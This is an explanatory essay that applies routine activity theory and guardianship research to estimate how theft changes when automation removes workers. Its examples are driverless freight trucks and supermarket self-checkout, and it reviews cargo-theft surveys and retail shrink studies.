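# Crime Opportunities Created When Automation Removes Human Guardians

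## How people at work prevent crime without being guards

Many people prevent crime at work although nobody hired them to do it. A lorry driver who spends the night in the cab at a roadside stop is there to sleep, but a thief who wants the televisions in the trailer has to break in a few metres from someone who may wake up, sound the horn and call the police. Many thieves will look for another trailer, so the haulier gets a night's protection while paying only for driving. A cashier protects a shop in much the same way, because customers have to bring their goods past someone who is watching.

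A company that replaces drivers or cashiers with machines also loses this protection. Criminologists who study opportunities for crime can investigate whether theft then rises, and by how much. Their best-known idea is routine activity theory.

### Routine activity theory

The American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published the theory in 1979, in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends*. It deals with predatory crime, in which an offender attacks a person or takes or damages someone else's property. Such a crime can happen only when a motivated offender meets a suitable target with no capable guardian present. A guardian is anyone whose presence or action protects the target. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a report for the British Home Office, Felson and Clarke (1998) stress that this is seldom a police officer or a security guard, and give the examples of a housewife, a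 doorman, a neighbour and a co-worker. They describe a target as suitable if the offender values it and can move it, see it and get to it.

Crime can therefore rise while the number of offenders stays the same. This can happen when there are more goods worth stealing, or when people's habits change and take them away from goods they used to be near. Cohen and Felson thought that both had happened in the United States after the Second World War. More women took paid jobs and more people lived alone, so more homes stood empty during the day, while the goods inside them became lighter and easier to carry off. To test the idea, they estimated the share of households in each year from 1947 to 1974 that had a working wife or no married couple, and would therefore be empty more often. Years with a higher share had higher official rates of burglary, robbery and the other serious crimes in the test.

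Two decades later, Felson and Clarke still considered this the best explanation for the rise in burglary in America and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s. They report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale. However, these are correlations between national trends, and many other things also rose between 1947 and 1974. They make the mechanism plausible, but a haulier can't use them to estimate how many thefts to expect after removing the driver from one truck.

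*Mere presence of informal guardians deters burglars* (van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that comes closer to the individual case than the national figures do. In it, 181 imprisoned burglars and 172 university students looked over a virtual neighbourhood as if planning a break-in. Some participants met nobody in the street, while others met a person who was just present, who watched them, or who intervened. The person's presence deterred both burglars and students, and watching or intervening added very little, according to *Burglary in Virtual Reality*, a dissertation on the same experiment. Participants had no real loot to gain and no risk of prison, and the setting was a residential street rather than a lorry park. Still, the experiment varied only the guardian, which is impossible with the national figures.

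### Guardians, place managers and handlers

Later work divided the protective role by what a person watches over. Felson's *Those Who Discourage Crime* (1995) adopted criminologist John Eck's scheme, in which guardians watch targets, place managers look after places, and handlers have personal influence over offenders. A parent is the standard example of a handler. In a depot, the handler might be a foreman whose good opinion a tempted employee wants to keep.

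Place managers are responsible for how a place is run, and Felson's examples include receptionists, janitors and bus drivers. The encyclopedia entry *Place Managers and Crime Places* gives them four functions: organising the space, regulating conduct, controlling access and acquiring resources. It counts buses, trains, ships and aircraft as places and the firms that operate them as managers. A railway that takes the conductor off a train therefore still manages the train, but it has lost the person through whom it regulated conduct on board.

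Some researchers have measured guardianship by counting burglar alarms, locks, dogs or even the weapons that people carry. *Guardianship for crime prevention* (Hollis-Peel, Reynald and colleagues, 2011) keeps the term for human beings, who may deter a crime intentionally or not, and counts a camera only if somebody is actively monitoring it. *The capable guardian in routine activities theory* (Hollis, Felson and Welsh, 2013) reviews three decades of reinterpretation and likewise proposes a definition in keeping with the original one. A lock makes a target harder to take and may be an excellent substitute for a worker, but it does a different job and fails in different ways. An estimator who counts both as guardianship will assume that one replaces the other.

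A capable guardian may need more than to be in the right place. Reynald (2010), in *Guardians on Guardianship*, drew on interviews with 255 residents in and around The Hague and identified three further conditions: willingness to keep watch, ability to recognise a potential offender, and willingness to step in. About 15% of the residents said they paid no attention to their street. Those who did watch relied heavily on familiarity, and one said you had to have lived there for some years to know what was suspicious. Familiarity surely matters at work too. A gatehouse clerk who knows the regular drivers is more likely than a temporary replacement to notice a stranger in a familiar company's jacket.

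In *On preventive guardianship*, Elffers (2023) argues that guardians prevent crime almost entirely by being present. An offender deciding whether to begin cannot tell which bystanders are attentive or brave, and does not want to find out. Even the chance that somebody might appear can be enough to deter them. Elffers says a sleeping person may act as a guardian, since a thief may fear waking them, although someone awake is a stronger deterrent. The virtual-reality results support this view for burglary.

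A worker's presence alone can deter some crimes, but not fraud. A man who arrives at a warehouse with forged collection papers wants to meet a clerk, because he needs someone to hand him the load. The clerk can stop him only by noticing that something is wrong. So the first thing to establish about any worker is which crimes their presence discouraged and which ones they had to detect.

Deterrence in Elffers's account also depends partly on offenders not knowing whether anyone is watching, and automation can remove that doubt. A thief who looks at an ordinary parked lorry does not know whether the driver is asleep, awake or away at dinner, but he can be sure there is no driver in a type of lorry that never carries one.

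### Incidental guarding

Felson ranked people by how much responsibility they have for preventing crime. Owners and their friends and relatives come first, followed by employees with an assigned duty, such as the clerk in charge of a jewellery cabinet, and then employees whose responsibility is only diffuse. His example is a department-store accountant who, on the way to lunch, sees someone hovering near goods that shoplifters like and asks, "May I help you?" Bystanders come last. Felson expected people further down the list to act less often and less directly, and he thought that a bystander who first has to find someone in charge may well be too late. He argued this from plausibility, and Elffers had more confidence in passers-by. But both agree that the accountant protects the stock without having been asked to.

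Incidental guarding is the protection a worker gives as a by-product of another job. All the protection the accountant gives the shop floor is incidental, and so is much of the jewellery clerk's, since the clerk spends most of the day selling.

Hardly anyone records the crimes that workers prevent by being present. Elffers points out that the workers themselves usually don't know they have prevented one, because the thief looks like any other passer-by and walks on. The criminologist Christopher Schreck similarly notes that when precautions of any kind work, nothing happens that a newspaper would print. There is also nothing for a company to enter in an incident log, so incidental guarding appears in no security budget. A manager who compares the price of a machine with the wages it saves will therefore overlook the lost protection. That loss shows up later as missing stock or insurance claims,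 quite possibly in another department's accounts.

Elffers gives industrial estates at night as an example of places without the informal protection that people at work provide. Staff, suppliers and customers have gone home but the goods remain, so owners have to buy security. The amount they spend is a rough guide to the value of what the daytime workforce provides for free, though night differs from day in other ways too. The police could not easily fill the gap. Elffers compares about 50,000 Dutch officers, most of them busy with other work, with some 14 million residents able to act as guardians.

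There is little direct evidence on incidental guarding. Hollis-Peel and colleagues found that evaluations of guardianship programmes generally supported the theory, but that good field tests were missing. The programmes, such as security guards, citizen patrols and neighbourhood watch, were all meant to prevent crime, so none tested people who prevent it by accident. Such effects are hard to detect partly because crime is rare at any one spot. Elffers doubts that anyone could detect the effect on crime of moving a single bus stop, and thinks researchers would have to study many such changes together. For the same reason, a company that removes the staff from one site for three months and sees no extra theft has learned very little.

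### Three changes that share the name automation

People use the word "automation" for at least three different things that can happen to a worker, and the consequences for crime differ.

In the simplest case, automation removes a worker and nobody replaces them, as when a driverless truck travels with an empty cab. Nobody is with the load to notice a crime or respond to it, and anyone who recognises the truck as driverless can work that out.

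In other cases, the worker moves to a remote screen. They may still notice a theft, and with good cameras may notice more than a tired person on the spot. But they may be watching a dozen sites, and they cannot walk over and ask a question. If an offender does not know that anyone is watching, remote monitoring can help catch him afterwards but will not deter him.

Self-checkout is an example of the remaining kind, in which the customer does the work. The shop may have as many people in it as before, but the person who records each sale now gains if an item goes unrecorded, and an honest mistake looks the same as a theft.

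Situational crime prevention means reducing crime by changing its setting so that crime becomes harder, riskier or less rewarding. Felson and Clarke add removing excuses as another aim. Taking away a worker can undo several of these at once. At a self-checkout, a thief runs less risk of being caught and can claim, "I thought it had scanned." Automation can also reduce crime. A bus that no longer takes cash has no takings to steal, so a robber has less reason to board it.

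In 1997, the British criminologist Ken Pease used the term "crime harvest" for the period when offenders heavily exploit a new product or system before anyone adds protection to it. Designers tend to think about crime late, so the fixes arrive after the losses. Felson and Clarke describe a related pattern in goods that thieves want to keep or resell. Theft is low while a product is new and exotic, climbs as it spreads through a mass market, and drops once nearly everyone can afford one. They expected laptops to follow this course, as calculators had. The first pattern comes from weak design and the second from demand for the goods, but both give reason to distrust early figures. A pilot with twenty vehicles, for example, takes place before most thieves have had any reason to study them.

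### The objection about motive

Critics of routine activity theory complain that it takes the offender's motivation as given. It doesn't explain why some people steal and most don't, so to anyone who wants to know the roots of crime, it seems to leave out the main part.

A forecast of crime opportunities needs a rough estimate of how many potential offenders there are, but it doesn't need to explain why they offend. Elffers notes that a person who steps out of the front door prevents nothing if no thief is about. By the same logic, an unattended machine on a remote farm road may go years without a theft. The number of offenders can also change. Felson and Clarke cite experiments from the 1920s in which researchers gave American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal coins, and only a few resisted every temptation. They argue that a shop where stealing is easy produces more thieves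 as well as more thefts per thief. If they are right, a forecast based on the number of known offenders will underestimate theft after a shop removes its cashiers.

Another objection, to the word "capable", seems to me harder to answer. If a theft takes place in front of a guard, a defender of the theory can say that the guard was not capable. Elffers comes close to this when he treats repeated crime at a place as a sign that offenders saw its guardians as missing or inadequate. Used this way, the theory can't predict anything, because it fits every outcome. Researchers can avoid this by writing down who counts as a guardian, against which crime, and what they would have to see or do, before looking at the losses.

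An estimate for a particular system has to begin with a list of the crimes the worker prevented and those that only the worker made possible, such as theft from the till. The next step is to look at cases where somebody measured losses before and after automation, first in shops and then in transport and payments. Cargo theft figures need checking before they can serve as a baseline, and frauds in which nobody checks in person need separate treatment from thefts that a bystander might see. The incident records for driverless vehicles and delivery robots are shorter and less complete. All this evidence can then be used to choose a replacement for the guardian and work out what the whole change costs. AI agents, meaning AI systems that buy, book or approve things with little step-by-step human direction, come last because a forecast for them has to take most of its numbers from the older cases.

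## Listing what the removed worker prevented and what the worker made possible

Somebody should list both the crimes the worker prevented and the crimes the worker made possible before the worker leaves, while the worker can still answer questions. An estimator who lists only the prevented crimes will conclude that automation increases crime, and one who considers only dishonest staff will conclude that it reduces crime.

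### Eight protective functions

The job has to come apart into pieces small enough that a machine plainly does or does not do each one. Eight functions cover most jobs:

1. Being seen: an offender sees that somebody is there and goes elsewhere.
2. Noticing: the worker sees or hears that something is wrong.
3. Checking: the worker compares a face with a licence, or goods with the paperwork.
4. Controlling access: the worker locks, unlocks, admits people or keeps them out.
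5. Refusing: the worker declines to hand over goods or to follow an odd instruction.
6. Calling for help: the worker alerts a colleague, a passer-by or the police.
7. Moving the target away: a driver drives off, or a cashier puts the notes in the safe.
8. Giving evidence: the worker later tells the police or the insurer what happened.

The list should record whether the new system performs each function, performs it more slowly, or drops it. For slower functions, it should also record how long they take, because help is of little use once the offender has finished. If thieves need ten minutes to take part of a load, and a remote operator immediately sees the trailer doors open but a patrol takes forty minutes to arrive, the system still detects the theft but loses nearly all the benefit of calling for help. Each function should be assessed separately for each crime, because a worker's presence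 deters break-ins but not fraud.

The comparison should be with what the worker would realistically have done. *When scripts and guardianship unite*, by Leclerc and Reynald, breaks a guardian's intervention into twelve stages. The guardian must first be available and able to act, then notice the offence, monitor it, take responsibility and decide to act, before alerting others, approaching the offender and reporting the incident. The model is theoretical, but people clearly stop partway through. The paper cites Reynald's Dutch interviews, in which only 16% of 217 residents were willing to intervene directly and 20% would have done nothing. Most of the others preferred to call the police. Tim Barnum and colleagues found similar reluctance when they showed people a virtual scene of sexual harassment in a bar. Nearly half chose to watch and wait, and about 30% were willing to step in physically,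 according to *Reactive guardianship*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law. Workers have more reason than bystanders to protect their employer's goods, but it is still safer to assume that a lorry driver would be visible and phone for help than that he would fight off thieves.

A worker's refusal to follow a suspicious instruction is easy to overlook because it leaves little trace. *The Fight Against Cargo Theft* (Short and Murray, 2025), a report for the American Transportation Research Institute, describes a driver taking a load from Texas to Georgia who received text messages from a fake dispatcher redirecting him to California. The driver became suspicious and contacted the broker who had arranged the shipment, which helped stop the theft. Another driver in the report, probably misled by a dispatcher, took a truckload of premium vodka to California instead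 of Minnesota, and nobody recovered it. So drivers refuse fraudulent instructions only some of the time. A driverless truck will go wherever an authorised instruction sends it, unless its designers have built in a way to check changes of destination.

### Crimes that needed the worker

Workers can steal, or help thieves who have bribed or planted them. They can also hold cash that robbers want, and robbers can threaten them or take them hostage.

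Insider theft in freight is rarely measured. Short and Murray asked companies that had suffered cargo theft whether they had ever known or suspected that an employee was involved. Of the carriers, which run the trucks, 23.3% said yes, compared with 4.1% of the logistics firms, which mostly arrange transport for others. Short and Murray point out that many of these logistics firms have no employees who touch the freight.

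The survey counted carriers rather than thefts, so it doesn't show that a quarter of cargo thefts will disappear along with the drivers. A carrier with hundreds of thefts and one suspected employee counts the same as a carrier whose only theft was an inside job. Ninety-five carriers chose to answer, and about 62 of them had ever had a theft, so 23.3% is around 14 companies and 4.1% is probably a single firm. The question also covered every employee, including the warehouse and yard staff who will still be there after the drivers are gone.

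Older figures are also hard to use. Heavy Duty Trucking (2014) reported on a white paper by the security firm FreightWatch International in which thefts by drivers rose 76% in 2013, to 389% above their 2011 level. These figures imply that such thefts nearly tripled between 2011 and 2012. Growth that fast suggests a small starting number or a change in recording, and the percentages don't show what share of all thefts drivers commit.

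FleetOwner's *How cargo theft is changing in 2026* (April 2026) describes a newer kind of insider. Brokers had become better at vetting carriers, so theft groups began sending their own people to work as drivers for honest carriers. The driver hauls ordinary loads until a valuable one comes up, then parks and walks away while the rest of the group steals it. The carrier often fires the driver for leaving the load unattended, and the driver finds work at another company. According to FreightWaves' *Cargo theft is changing, and the risk is now inside the truck*, insiders used to pass on information while somebody else did the stealing, but a planted driver also controls where the load goes. The method spreads slowly because the driver has to get hired, earn some trust and wait.

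Nobody has published a count of these cases. Both articles rely on Scott Cornell, a cargo security executive, and the warning covered in Heavy Duty Trucking's *New Trojan Driver Cargo Theft Scam Bypasses Carrier Vetting Systems* came from TAPA Americas, a trade body he chairs, so the three reports are really one source. Transport Topics' *Strategic Cargo Theft Keeps Evolving to Evade Vetting* cites panellists at an industry panel that same month, who said thieves pay about $15,000 to get inside a carrier, through a hired driver or a bought registration number, and reach loads worth roughly $300,000 on average. If those figures are even roughly right, thieves can afford many failed attempts.

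Such a group can't plant a driver in a driverless truck, but it may be able to bribe someone else. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, says it strictly controls who can launch a truck in driverless mode and trains its remote staff to detect and handle threats. This is the company's own account, but it identifies the jobs that now include the driver's former control over the load. Someone with access to the dispatch system might be able to give away several trailers at once, whereas a corrupt driver can give away only one at a time, so the inventory should include the new insiders as well as the old ones.

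Cash matters less in long-haul freight than it did on buses before they required exact fares. Still, *Cargo Crime*, from Britain's National Business Crime Centre, advises drivers to pay for parking by card so that they carry less cash.

Threats to drivers are rare in the available figures. One large freight company in Short and Murray's report had 201 thefts in 2023, excluding those in which thieves took only part of a load. Three involved physical violence against a driver or somebody else, and the company reported no weapons. *What are cargo theft techniques?*, from the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, describes a worse kind, in which armed thieves get a driver to stop and then detain him, but gives no numbers. Threats to drivers still belong on the list because records of stolen goods don't include injuries, so anyone who works only from cargo losses will miss one of the clearest benefits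 of an empty cab.

### Crime scripts

To show when each function on the list mattered, criminologists use crime scripts. Derek Cornish (1994) adapted the idea from cognitive science in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. Psychologists had proposed that people know how to behave in a restaurant because they carry a mental script of entering, waiting for a table, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. Cornish argued that crimes have scripts too. The offender prepares, enters the setting, waits for the right conditions or creates them, commits the act, deals with the aftermath and gets away. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes the stages as scenes, the people as the cast and the tools as props.

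Many crime scripts continue well after the theft. Cornish divides professional car theft into theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal, and notes that the police may concentrate on disguise because identifying stolen cars is part of their work. For similar reasons, a haulier is likely to concentrate on the moment the goods left the trailer. Writing out every stage makes the estimator consider the other stages too.

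A driver can help protect a parked trailer at each stage of a theft. While the thieves are still choosing a target, he may notice a car that has followed him from the warehouse. When they approach, they can see that the cab is occupied. Noise during the break-in may wake him, and an early call gives the police a chance to find the goods before anyone has moved them far. His statement about when and where the theft happened may also help to trace the goods when they are resold. A driverless truck loses some protection at each stage, but if it doesn't park for the night, the thieves don't get the parked trailer they were waiting for.

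Cornish wanted scripts to be narrow and built up from particular cases. Someone who steals a car for a joyride and someone who steals one for export need different things, and a precaution against one may not hinder the other. Freight theft needs at least three scripts: one for pilferage, in which thieves take part of a load; one for straight theft, in which they physically take all of it; and one for strategic theft, in which they trick somebody into handing it over.

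*Rewriting the Script* (Ekblom and Gill, 2015) criticises the concept's foundation in psychology as unclear and too narrow. That matters less to someone who only wants a checklist of stages. Cornish himself raises a more practical difficulty. Offenders develop their scripts largely by finding ways around obstacles, so the scripts change when the obstacles do. A script compiled from thefts of attended trucks includes steps that thieves took because of the driver. Thieves can skip those steps when the cab is empty, so an estimator who keeps them in will overestimate how hard the crime is.

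### A long-haul driver, stage by stage

The example below assumes a truck that runs between terminals with nobody aboard. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, describes this arrangement in ABC7 News' *Self-driving trucks transport goods on Texas freeways in expansion push*. Customers bring a trailer to one Aurora terminal and collect it from another, so people still handle it at both ends. A truck described as "driverless" may still have someone aboard, so this is worth checking. Heavy Duty Trucking reports nearly 440,000 driverless miles for Aurora's system by the end of June 2026, but Aurora had put an observer in the driver's seat of earlier trucks at the request of the truck maker Paccar. The observer was there to monitor the trip and help with breakdowns, but would have looked much like a driver to a thief.

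| Stage | What the driver did | What a driverless truck keeps | What it loses | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup | Checked the load and seal against the papers; questioned odd changes | Checks by terminal staff | A second person who might doubt the load or the instructions | No planted driver on the long leg; control over who can launch the truck |
| On the road | Noticed a following car; queried a new destination; dealt with the unexpected | Tracking, sensors and remote staff who can call the police | Someone on the spot who can question, improvise or speak to people | Nobody to threaten or take hostage; no detour by a dishonest driver |
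| At rest | Was visible in the cab; heard noises; chose where and how to park | Tracking, and door alarms if the owner fits them | Presence, and the thief's doubt about whether anyone is awake | Far fewer hours at rest |
| Delivery | Noticed a wrong address or broken seal; watched the unloading | Seal and paperwork checks by terminal staff | A witness who travelled with the load | A full log of the route and stops; no driver to divert the load |

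The largest changes are in the row for rest. A reporter for the American public radio station WYSU (2025) looked inside a Volvo truck built for driverless use and found an empty space where the bed, microwave and television would have been, so nobody will be sleeping there. But Axios' *Driverless trucks are rolling in Texas, ushering in new era* (2025) points out that driverless trucks can run around the clock, without the regular breaks human drivers have to take.

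These effects oppose each other. To compare them, note that thefts at rest equal the hours a truck stands still multiplied by the theft rate per hour. If a truck with a driver stands for ten hours a day and a driverless one for one hour, the driverless truck would suffer more thefts at rest only if thieves hit it more than ten times as often per hour. The hours standing still must include time at terminals, though. If trailers arrive at three in the morning and wait for a customer who opens at eight, some of the exposure has only moved from the lay-by to the yard.

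The locations of current thefts show how much each row matters. Carriers in Short and Murray's survey reported 16.9% of their thefts at truck stops and rest areas, 19.4% at other overnight parking places and 24.3% at their own terminals. More than a third therefore happened where drivers rest, so carriers may benefit a good deal from trucks that don't need to stop for rest. But half of logistics firms' thefts happened at customers' pickup points, before a truck like Aurora's would have the trailer.

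Drivers were not present for all the thefts involving parked trucks or trailers, either, because they drop trailers and leave them, or go for a meal. An undated FleetOwner article reports a suggestion from CargoNet, a theft-reporting network, that carriers pay drivers to complete online training, partly because it encourages them to stay with the truck. This advice suggests that some cabs are empty for at least part of the night.

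### How the inventory goes wrong

A job description is a quick but poor source for this list. A driver's will probably mention driving, paperwork and vehicle checks, but it may leave out the habits that Short and Murray collected from carriers, such as backing a trailer against a wall so that nobody can open the doors, or driving perhaps 200 miles after pickup before the first stop, to shake off anyone following. A driverless truck can delay its first stop more reliably than a person, but only if somebody knows to ask for it. When habits like these disappear unnoticed, the losses tend to show up as pilferage. Receivers may discover it only at delivery, far from where the theft happened, so the records show more short deliveries with no known location, and the warehouse may get the blame.

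A list based only on interviews with managers will be incomplete. Managers know about reported incidents, but drivers and night clerks know which gate doesn't shut, who turns up without papers and which colleague everyone suspects. FreightWaves' *Nobody is asking the hard questions*, an article about driverless trucks that break down at night, argues that career drivers should have this discussion on their own terms. Offenders are also worth interviewing where possible. Cornish recommended asking them about failed and abandoned attempts, which managers have usually never heard of.

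Loss records can mislead in both directions if nobody asks what the worker prevented and what the worker made possible. A carrier that unknowingly hires a driver planted by thieves will record the loss as an ordinary theft. An estimator will then assume the theft happened despite the driver and expect at least as many thefts without one, when the driver made it possible. Crimes that workers used to prevent are missing from the records, so they appear as a new type of loss once the workers are gone. The two errors may offset each other, so the forecast total can look right even though its parts are wrong.

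The last common error is to write "camera" beside every function the worker performed. However well it deters thieves, a camera that nobody watches cannot call for help or refuse anything. Noticing is only the third of twelve stages in Leclerc and Reynald's sequence. The inventory should therefore state who receives each alert, what that person may do, and how long the response takes. If nobody has that role, the loss records will contain thefts with exact times and good pictures, but few interrupted attempts and little recovered cargo.

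## Measuring how losses change when shops remove cashiers

Retailers have better figures than most businesses on the effects of removing workers, because they already count their stock. They work out what should be on the shelves from what they bought and sold, then count what is there. The difference, called shrink, is the stock lost to theft, fraud and error. It is usually given as a share of sales. Many shops count only once a year, so they may learn that losses rose after the cashiers left but not why.

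The *Self-Checkout Loss Report 2026* is the largest study of self-checkout, covering 39 retailers with a combined turnover of €1 trillion. The criminologist Matt Hopkins wrote it for ECR Retail Loss, an industry group. The University of Leicester (2026), where Hopkins works, reports that 54% of transactions went through self-checkout and that shrink rose by an average of 22% in the first year after installation. The Grocer reports that losses were 33% higher in stores with the machines than in stores without them.

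Both percentages are relative increases in shrink. If a supermarket sells €20 million of goods a year and loses 1% of that, a 22% increase raises its losses from €200,000 to €244,000, or from 1% of sales to 1.22%.

### Before and after installation

Comparing a store's losses before and after it removes cashiers keeps the neighbourhood, the building and most of the customers the same, so they can't explain a change. But other things change during the year. Briggs (2025) reports that shoplifting in the United Kingdom rose by 25% in 2023–24 and by another 13% the following year. A British store that installed self-checkout in that period would probably have lost more stock even if it had kept every cashier.

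A retailer can correct for this by installing the machines in some stores first and using the rest as a comparison. Suppose shrink rises from 1% to 1.22% of sales in the stores with new machines, and from 1% to 1.10% in the others over the same months. The machines then account for about 0.12 percentage points, roughly half of the 0.22-point increase. This works only if shrink would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the machines, which is doubtful if head office chose its busiest city stores for the first installations.

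Losses in the first year may also be a poor guide to later ones. They may be higher while staff learn to supervise the machines and customers learn to use them, but theft may increase later as some customers discover how easy it is to leave an item unscanned. A first-year average can't separate these effects, so a retailer should keep measuring for at least another year or two.

### Stores with and without the machines

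A comparison between stores can cover thousands of them and include machines that have been in place for years. It can also mislead, because large, busy stores have more reason to install self-checkout and may have had more theft to begin with. Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026) describes the stores behind the 33% figure as comparable, but notes that the effect varied widely with the retailer, the store format and the customers.

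ECR Retail Loss' *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018) compares losses in stores with and without fixed self-checkout machines at four retailers. In the three grocery comparisons, stores with the machines had losses 33% to 147% higher. At the fourth retailer, which did not sell groceries, losses were 8% higher. That retailer had at most four machines in a store and a supervisor who watched them closely. The researchers could not establish whether any of the groups of stores were properly matched, and they advised against averaging the four results.

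The 147% figure came from stores whose machines did not weigh the shopping to check it against what the customer had scanned. At the same grocer, stores whose machines did weigh it had losses 52% higher than stores with no machines. The scales may not explain the whole difference, because only 32 stores had machines without scales, compared with 740 that had them, and those 32 may have differed in other ways.

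Researchers can also test whether losses rise with self-checkout use. Two retailers gave ECR Retail Loss figures from just over 2,000 stores. Shrink was up to 21 basis points (0.21% of sales) higher in stores where 55–60% of transactions went through self-checkout than in stores where just over 30% did. A steady rise like this is better evidence than a comparison of stores with and without machines, because any other cause of the losses would also have to increase with use. However, stores with more self-checkout use could easily be larger or more often in city centres, and the researchers had no way to adjust for either difference.

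From this and other evidence, ECR Retail Loss proposed a rule, still widely quoted in the industry, that each 1% of sales moved to fixed self-checkout adds one basis point of shrink. The direct measurement behind it gave only 0.44 basis points and covered only items that customers failed to scan. The researchers raised this to one, based partly on interviews and their own experience. The comparison by use gives roughly 0.8, so the rule is a reasonable first guess, but direct measurement supports less than half of it.

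The rule is also easy to misapply. It predicts that a shop with half its sales going through the machines will lose an extra 0.5% of sales. The 2018 report called this a 75% increase because it took average grocery shrink to be 0.67% of sales. ECR Retail Loss' *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (2022) assumed shrink of 1.5% and called the same extra loss a 30% increase. It is therefore safer to express the extra loss as a share of sales than as a percentage rise in shrink.

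Analysts can also misjudge losses by confusing transactions with sales. Neerman (2026) reports in *Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage* that self-checkouts in Hopkins's study handled 54% of transactions but only 41% of sales, because people with full trolleys tend to go to a cashier. Using 54% in a rule meant for sales would overestimate the loss by about a third.

### Checking individual transactions

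Stock counts can't show where in the shop an item disappeared. Measuring losses at self-checkout machines requires comparing what customers took with what they scanned.

For the 2018 report, one company used software and human reviewers to look for unscanned items on video, while another had trained observers watch every self-checkout transaction in 20 stores for a week. Unscanned items were worth 0.44% of the two companies' €72 billion in self-checkout sales and made up 9.5% of the stores' recorded shrink. Both companies had switched off their weight checks, mainly to reduce alerts, so the 0.44% figure may be too high for shops that use weight checks. It also leaves out losses from customers who scanned the wrong item or walked away without paying.

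The other method is to stop customers and rescan their shopping. Retailers do this with scan-and-go, in which customers carry a handheld scanner around the shop. The results depend heavily on how thorough the check is. Five companies made 17 million partial checks, each of a few items, and found an error in 2.88% of them. One grocer made nearly 20,000 full checks on customers chosen at random and found an error in 43.4%.

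Part of this gap may come from differences between the retailers, but most of it could arise because partial checks miss most errors. Suppose 43.4% of trolleys contain one wrong item among 50, and an employee checks five items at random. The employee will find the error in a tenth of the faulty trolleys, or 4.3% of all trolleys checked. With 100 items in each trolley, the figure falls to 2.2%. A retailer that relies on partial checks could therefore believe it has a small problem when nearly half of its customers' trolleys contain an error.

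The estimated net loss was higher when checks were more thorough, rising from 0.31% to 4.68% of scan-and-go sales. An older study by Hopkins and Adrian Beck, also of the University of Leicester, found a loss rate of nearly 4%, according to Security Magazine's *Self-Checkouts at Grocery Stores Promote Theft* (2016). ASIS International's *Crime of Opportunity* says they analysed nearly 12 million shopping trips at four large British retailers between 2013 and 2015. Their study was about mobile scanning, and people who quote its loss rate for ordinary self-checkout machines are using a figure about nine times the one from the video reviews.

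All these figures describe losses at self-checkout, but a retailer needs to know how they compare with losses at staffed tills. Cashiers also miss items, and some deliberately let friends take goods without paying, which retailers call sweethearting. An early report, ECR Retail Loss' *The Impact and Control of Losses at the Self Checkout*, called for research into losses at staffed tills because nobody knew whether they were lower. The 2018 researchers still had no data on how much loss a shop avoids by having fewer cashiers.

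CSP Daily News' *Theft With Self-Checkout Amounts to 3.5% of Sales* reports an estimate by Grabango, which sells an alternative checkout technology, that self-checkout loses 3.5% of sales, more than 16 times as much as a cashier. This would put losses at staffed tills at about 0.2% of sales. Grabango had an interest in a high number for self-checkout, and its 3.5% is about eight times what the video reviews found.

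### The cost of one transaction

Hopkins's figures give a rough estimate of what a shop loses each time a customer uses a machine. Customers miss a scan in 1% to 4.8% of transactions, at an average cost of €2.50. In 0.18% to 0.2% of transactions, they choose the wrong product from the menu, which costs €1.50. Walkaways, in which a customer takes the goods without paying for any of them, cost €88 each but are much rarer. The table below uses two assumed rates for walkaways.

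| Type of loss | How often | Cost each | Cost per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed scan | 1% to 4.8% | €2.50 | 2.5 to 12 cents |
| Wrong product chosen | 0.18% to 0.2% | €1.50 | about 0.3 cents |
| Walkaway, low assumption | 1 in 10,000 | €88 | 0.9 cents |
| Walkaway, high assumption | 1 in 1,000 | €88 | 8.8 cents |

Without walkaways, the total is 2.8 to 12.3 cents. If the average shopper spends €25 at the machine, this is 0.1% to 0.5% of the sale, a range that includes the 0.44% from the video reviews. The cost of a missed scan has been steady too. In 2018, one British grocer listed 486,000 unscanned items found in its checks, worth just over €1.2 million, or about €2.50 each.

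The number of walkaways is important, but retailers don't agree on it. ECR Retail Loss' *Tackling the Self-Checkout “Walkaway” Problem* reports a 2025 survey of eighteen retailers, in which those that tracked walkaways typically put them at 0.3% to 0.7% of self-checkout sales. Some also estimated that walkaways made up 20% to 30% of all self-checkout losses. If both ranges applied to the same retailer, its total self-checkout losses would be between 1% and 3.5% of self-checkout sales, well above what the video reviews suggest.

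One possible explanation is that some counts include purchases that customers abandoned. Dremin's newsletter on Hopkins's study gives 90 walkaways per 10,000 transactions, but describes staff putting the goods back on the shelves afterwards. If customers had taken the goods, 90 walkaways at €88 each would cost an average of 79 cents per transaction, several times as much as all the other losses together. A shop can easily find unpaid transactions in its till records, but someone has to check the video to see whether the goods left the shop.

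### Whether losses have risen since 2018

Press accounts of Hopkins's study report two different measures of loss. The Grocer reports that self-checkout losses have increased since 2018 as a percentage of total store sales, while Convenience Store (2026) reports that total losses are no higher than they were then. Both can be true because total losses also include everything that disappears from the rest of the shop.

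Both accounts can be right if customers use the machines more. Dremin's figures fit this explanation. Between 2018 and 2024, self-checkout losses rose from 0.44% to 0.46% of the sales that pass through the machines, but from 0.12% to 0.28% of all store sales. Their share of total store losses rose from under 10% to 28.5%. On these numbers, total losses would have fallen from about 1.3% of store sales to about 1%.

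These figures are provisional. The same newsletter contains a formula in which moving 10% of transactions to self-checkout costs a shop 0.30% to 0.48% of its sales. That is impossible if the machines lose only 0.46% of what passes through them, and the formula's result is probably ten times too high. The 0.28% figure doesn't match either, since 0.46% of the 41% of sales that go through self-checkout would be 0.19%. But the broad explanation, that heavier use raised the losses while the rate per euro barely changed, doesn't depend on the exact figures.

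Steady total losses don't necessarily mean that retailers have solved the problem, because some have removed self-checkout machines, presumably from the stores where they did worst. TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026) reports that the American discount chain Dollar General took self-checkout out of 12,000 stores in 2024. When the worst stores leave the sample, the average improves even if nothing has changed in the others.

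### Theft and honest mistakes

When losses rise, theft may account for only part of the increase. Retailers in Hopkins's study attributed between 6% and 80% of their self-checkout losses to theft. If a store loses €22 more for every €100 it used to lose, and these shares apply to the increase, theft accounts for between about €1.30 and €17.60 of it. The Grocer nevertheless describes the entire 22% increase as theft.

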